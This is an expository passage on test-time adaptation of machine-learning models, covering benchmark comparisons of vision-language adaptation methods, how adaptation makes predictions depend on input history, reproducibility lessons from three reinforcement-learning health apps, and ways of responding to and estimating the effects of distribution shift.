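Newer studies adapt vision-language models such as CLIP, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts like "a photo of a cat". Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, compared 15 methods on 15 datasets under the same conditions. Earlier papers had often copied rival methods' results from other papers, which had used different texts or model versions.

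Eight of the methods are episodic, meaning they adapt to one image and then reset. TPT, an early example, makes 64 altered copies of the image, keeps those with low-entropy predictions and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of their averaged prediction. The other seven methods are online and carry information from one image to the next. Some leave the weights unchanged and store features of earlier test images in a cache to use in later predictions. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) states that cache-based methods generally adapt better than those that adjust the text prompt.

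Adaptation raised accuracy only slightly. On ten datasets of specialised categories, such as aircraft and flowers, CLIP with a ResNet-50 averaged 55.8% without adaptation and 57.8% with TPT. No later episodic method did better than TPT, and the best online method reached 59.4%. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, the averages were 40.7% without adaptation, 43.8% with TPT and 44.9% with the best later method. On the specialised datasets, online methods scored about one point higher than episodic ones on average. Sheng and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent, but three of the seven online methods scored below TPT.

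Results also varied by model and dataset. With SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but trained with a different objective, only TPT among seven episodic methods improved on the unadapted average for the specialised datasets, by 0.2 points. One method lowered that average by five points. Sheng and colleagues also combined adaptation with text that another method had already tuned on labelled examples. In that test, the online method DPE reduced accuracy on pet breeds from 86.9% to 61.4%.

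Sheng and colleagues also tested calibration, OOD detection and stability, and report that gains in accuracy often came with losses in these properties. One would expect this from the entropy formula, because a method that raises confidence on every input makes a low probability less useful as a warning.

The evidence for language models is thinner. In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep the weights fixed and let the model improve during use by extracting lessons from its own earlier answers. They report that this consistently beats both the unadapted model and representative adaptation methods on reasoning and open-ended tasks. They ran that comparison themselves, and in vision-language models such advantages mostly shrank when Sheng and colleagues tested rival methods under the same conditions.

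### The same input, a different answer

A model with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same input, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness. An adapting model does not. Let θ₀ be the trained weights, *B*ₜ the batch that arrives at time *t*, and *U* the update rule. Then

$$\hat{y}_t = f(B_t;\,\theta_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_t = U(\theta_{t-1}, B_t)$$

The predictions at time *t* therefore depend on every earlier batch and on their order. A radiologist who submits the same scan on Monday and Friday may get two different results, and two hospitals that install identical software will have different models within days. A published seed and the trained weights are no longer enough to reproduce a prediction.

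How much an answer depends on earlier inputs varies by method. When a model recalculates μ and σ, its answer depends only on the inputs in the batch. With an episodic method such as TPT, the answer depends on the input and the random alterations made to it, which a seed can fix. With Tent, it depends on the entire stream up to that point. With RDumb, it depends on what has arrived since the last reset, at most 64,000 images, so resetting limits how much data someone must keep to reproduce an answer. The answers of a language model that learns from its earlier answers also depend on history, even though its weights never change.

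Press and colleagues tested how the order of image damage affects accuracy by running each method on the same images from the older benchmark, with the 15 kinds of damage in ten different orders. Without adaptation, accuracy was 18.0% every time. With Tent it was 15.6 ± 3.5%, and with EATA 41.8 ± 0.98%. Accuracy varied most with SLR (12.4 ± 7.7%), which tries to prevent collapse by encouraging the model to use all labels equally often and by leaving the last layer unchanged. Resetting the model, as RDumb does, made accuracy both higher and more repeatable, at 46.5 ± 0.15%.

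The paper prints these same spreads beside different averages for a second benchmark, which suggests a copying error in one of the two columns. The spreads also describe overall accuracy, which can stay almost constant while many individual predictions change, as the retraining experiments showed. To measure the effect on a single user, researchers would have to send the same inputs to models that had adapted to different streams and count the labels that differed. Sheng and colleagues kept the order of the stream fixed in the vision-language benchmark, so it could not detect an effect of order.

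### Three health apps that learned during trials

Some systems continue to adapt to feedback after deployment. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, describe three phone apps they helped build and test in clinical trials. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. Oralytics decides twice a day whether to send a message about toothbrushing. MiWaves also decides twice a day whether to send a message, in its case to young adults who want to reduce their cannabis use. All three use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns from their results.

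In these trials, the algorithm influences the data it learns from. A message may change how someone brushes their teeth, and the brushing data then affect the next decision. A small fault can therefore alter everything that follows. Ghosh and colleagues use the term "deployment reproducibility" for the ability to show that the same inputs and the same model state lead to the same decision, and several incidents made this harder:

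- In one HeartSteps deployment, recent step counts sometimes arrived too late, so the algorithm used estimates instead. Nobody logged the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them. Researchers could not reconstruct why the algorithm had made some of its decisions.
- In Oralytics, brushing data arrived late when people docked the toothbrush badly or lost their connection. The toothbrush had no storage of its own, so some data disappeared for good.
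- In the MiWaves pilot, the algorithm and the rest of the server software shared one machine, ran short of memory and crashed together.
- Also in MiWaves, a bug made the algorithm misjudge the time of day. The developers corrected it during the study and gave the new code its own version number, so that each decision could be matched to the code behind it.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend logging all inputs, outputs, model states, update steps and random seeds, along with the time on the user's device. The log should also keep any estimated value exactly as the algorithm used it, even after the true value arrives. Suppose an app estimates that a user took 4,000 steps and sends no message, but the true count is 900. A replay with the true count might send the message, wrongly suggesting that the software had malfunctioned.

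They also recommend a fixed fallback for failures. When Oralytics could not retrieve the data for a decision, it chose between its options with equal probability, so staff didn't have to improvise and the resulting data remained usable. For Oralytics and MiWaves, the researchers recalculated the model's parameters from the stored data after each update and checked them against the logs.

These reports come from the people who built the systems. They show that the failures happened, but not how common they are or how much each precaution helps. Ghosh and colleagues advise against changing an algorithm during a trial, but leaving the MiWaves bug in place would have been worse. Developers also can't control some causes of failure, such as the maker of a fitness tracker changing how it counts steps without telling anyone.

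A successful replay confirms that the recorded data stream led to the recorded decisions. It doesn't show whether the algorithm would have learned the same policy from another group of patients, which is the question replicable online learning addresses.

### What it means to repeat an adaptive workflow

Scientific software adapts too when a model chooses the next experiment or simulation, as in active learning with MOCU. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, reviews such systems and argues that exact repetition may be impossible or even undesirable. He proposes four possible standards:

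- exact replay of the execution
- equivalent decisions
- statistically equivalent scientific outcomes
- a reproducible reconstruction of the evidence that justified each decision

In Prastalo and Jablonka's mutation dataset, the top-ten lists from two runs had little overlap but were mostly correct. A laboratory that followed one list and then the other would fail the test of equivalent decisions but probably pass the test of equivalent outcomes. Alnasir lets each field choose its standard and asks researchers to state which one they mean. His review compares concepts and existing systems, but does not measure how often any system meets a given standard.

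Replaying a run exactly requires a copy of the model and, according to Alnasir, the state of the training algorithm, the random number generator, the order of the data, the queue of candidates and the stopping rule. All of these must come from the same moment. DeepDriveMD, for example, simulates how molecules move, trains a model on the results and uses it to choose where the next simulations start. If the simulations were restored from one moment and the model from another after a crash, the program could run without errors but no longer follow the original course of the research.

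The fourth standard is useful where replay fails. For each decision, the system would record the model version, the exact input, the stated uncertainty, the rule that turned the output into an action, and the action itself. Someone could then judge whether a decision was reasonable, even if nobody could reproduce it. Packaging the software in a container, a common way to preserve its environment, does not record any of this.

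### Choosing a response to a shift

Adaptation is one of several responses when inputs change, and each needs something different.

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A threshold for uncertainty and someone to handle the referred cases | Confident errors get through, or too many cases go to people |
| Reset | A copy of the original model and a reset interval | The original model may also do badly on the new inputs |
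| Retrain with labels | True answers from after the shift | The answers arrive too late |
| Adapt without labels | A stream of new inputs | Mistakes reinforce themselves, and answers depend on history |
| Monitor and repair | Records of how the data were produced, and older labelled data | The cause goes unnoticed or cannot be reproduced |

Abstaining is the least disruptive option, since the model stays the same and its answers remain repeatable. Alnasir suggests, for example, rejecting a low-confidence output, passing it to a person or running another simulation. All of these rely on the model being uncertain when it is wrong, but in Ovadia's test with unknown bacteria, the model was often wrong without being uncertain.

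Retraining with labels is the only response in the table that can teach a model a new relationship between inputs and answers, but it can be slow. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online retailer that predicted which new customers would not buy again within a year. The company trained its model in September 2013 on people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it had launched its first "buy one, get two free" offer, after years in which no discount had exceeded 20%. Customers who joined after the offer began had no labels when the model was trained, because none of them had been customers for a full year.

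The model's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 on customers who joined from October 2013 onward, and a second type of model did about as badly. The mix of customers had changed, and large discounts sent by email, previously associated with a higher risk of losing the customer, were now associated with a lower risk. This reversal is a concept shift, which adapting without labels could not have revealed. The researchers still had access to the new data, so they redesigned the model and began to update it continually.

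Some apparent shifts are faults in the data. In a music streaming service, recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because a database error replaces the listening history of some users with zeros, which says nothing about their plans. A model that adapted to the zeros might fit the fault and then need to adapt again after the repair. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, try to separate the two causes and estimate the damage without new labels:

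1. Use technical records, such as a flag for failed database lookups, to find out which faults occur in the new data and how often.
2. Introduce the same faults at the same rate into older data with known labels.
3. Reweight the older records so that they match the current population on the features that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the known labels.
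5. Repeat the test with one fault removed. The difference in score estimates the benefit of repairing it.

Treating every change in the data as a change in the population can be worse than ignoring it. Leest and colleagues tested this by estimating a model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that happen with the share of cancellations that the model predicts. When users actually listened less, ordinary reweighting estimated the score to within 0.01. When a database error caused the drop in recorded listening, reweighting was off by 0.16, while assuming that nothing had changed was off by 0.09.

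Their combined method usually did better. Across the twelve TableShift datasets with simulated missing values, its average error in estimating F1 was 2.6 points, against 4.0 for reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave an error of 2.9 points and the combined method 3.4. These experiments also simulated the faults, and most assumed that engineers had already identified every one. Accuracy declined as the number of unidentified faults rose.

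Leest and colleagues spend twelve weeks following a model that predicts cancellations. They add five faults to real data, and labels arrive after 37 days. They call the case illustrative because nobody used the method to run a live service. In week 6, the most visible fault was a database lookup that failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting the codes for payment methods would have gained the most. By week 12, restoring out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

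The method also missed the sharpest decline, in week 8. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled from the week before, and the model did worse even without the added faults, for reasons Leest and colleagues could not establish. Their reweighting assumes that people who match on the unaffected features still behave as they did in the older data. A reversal like the one in the retailer's discount emails would break that assumption, and the estimate would stay wrong until new labels arrived.
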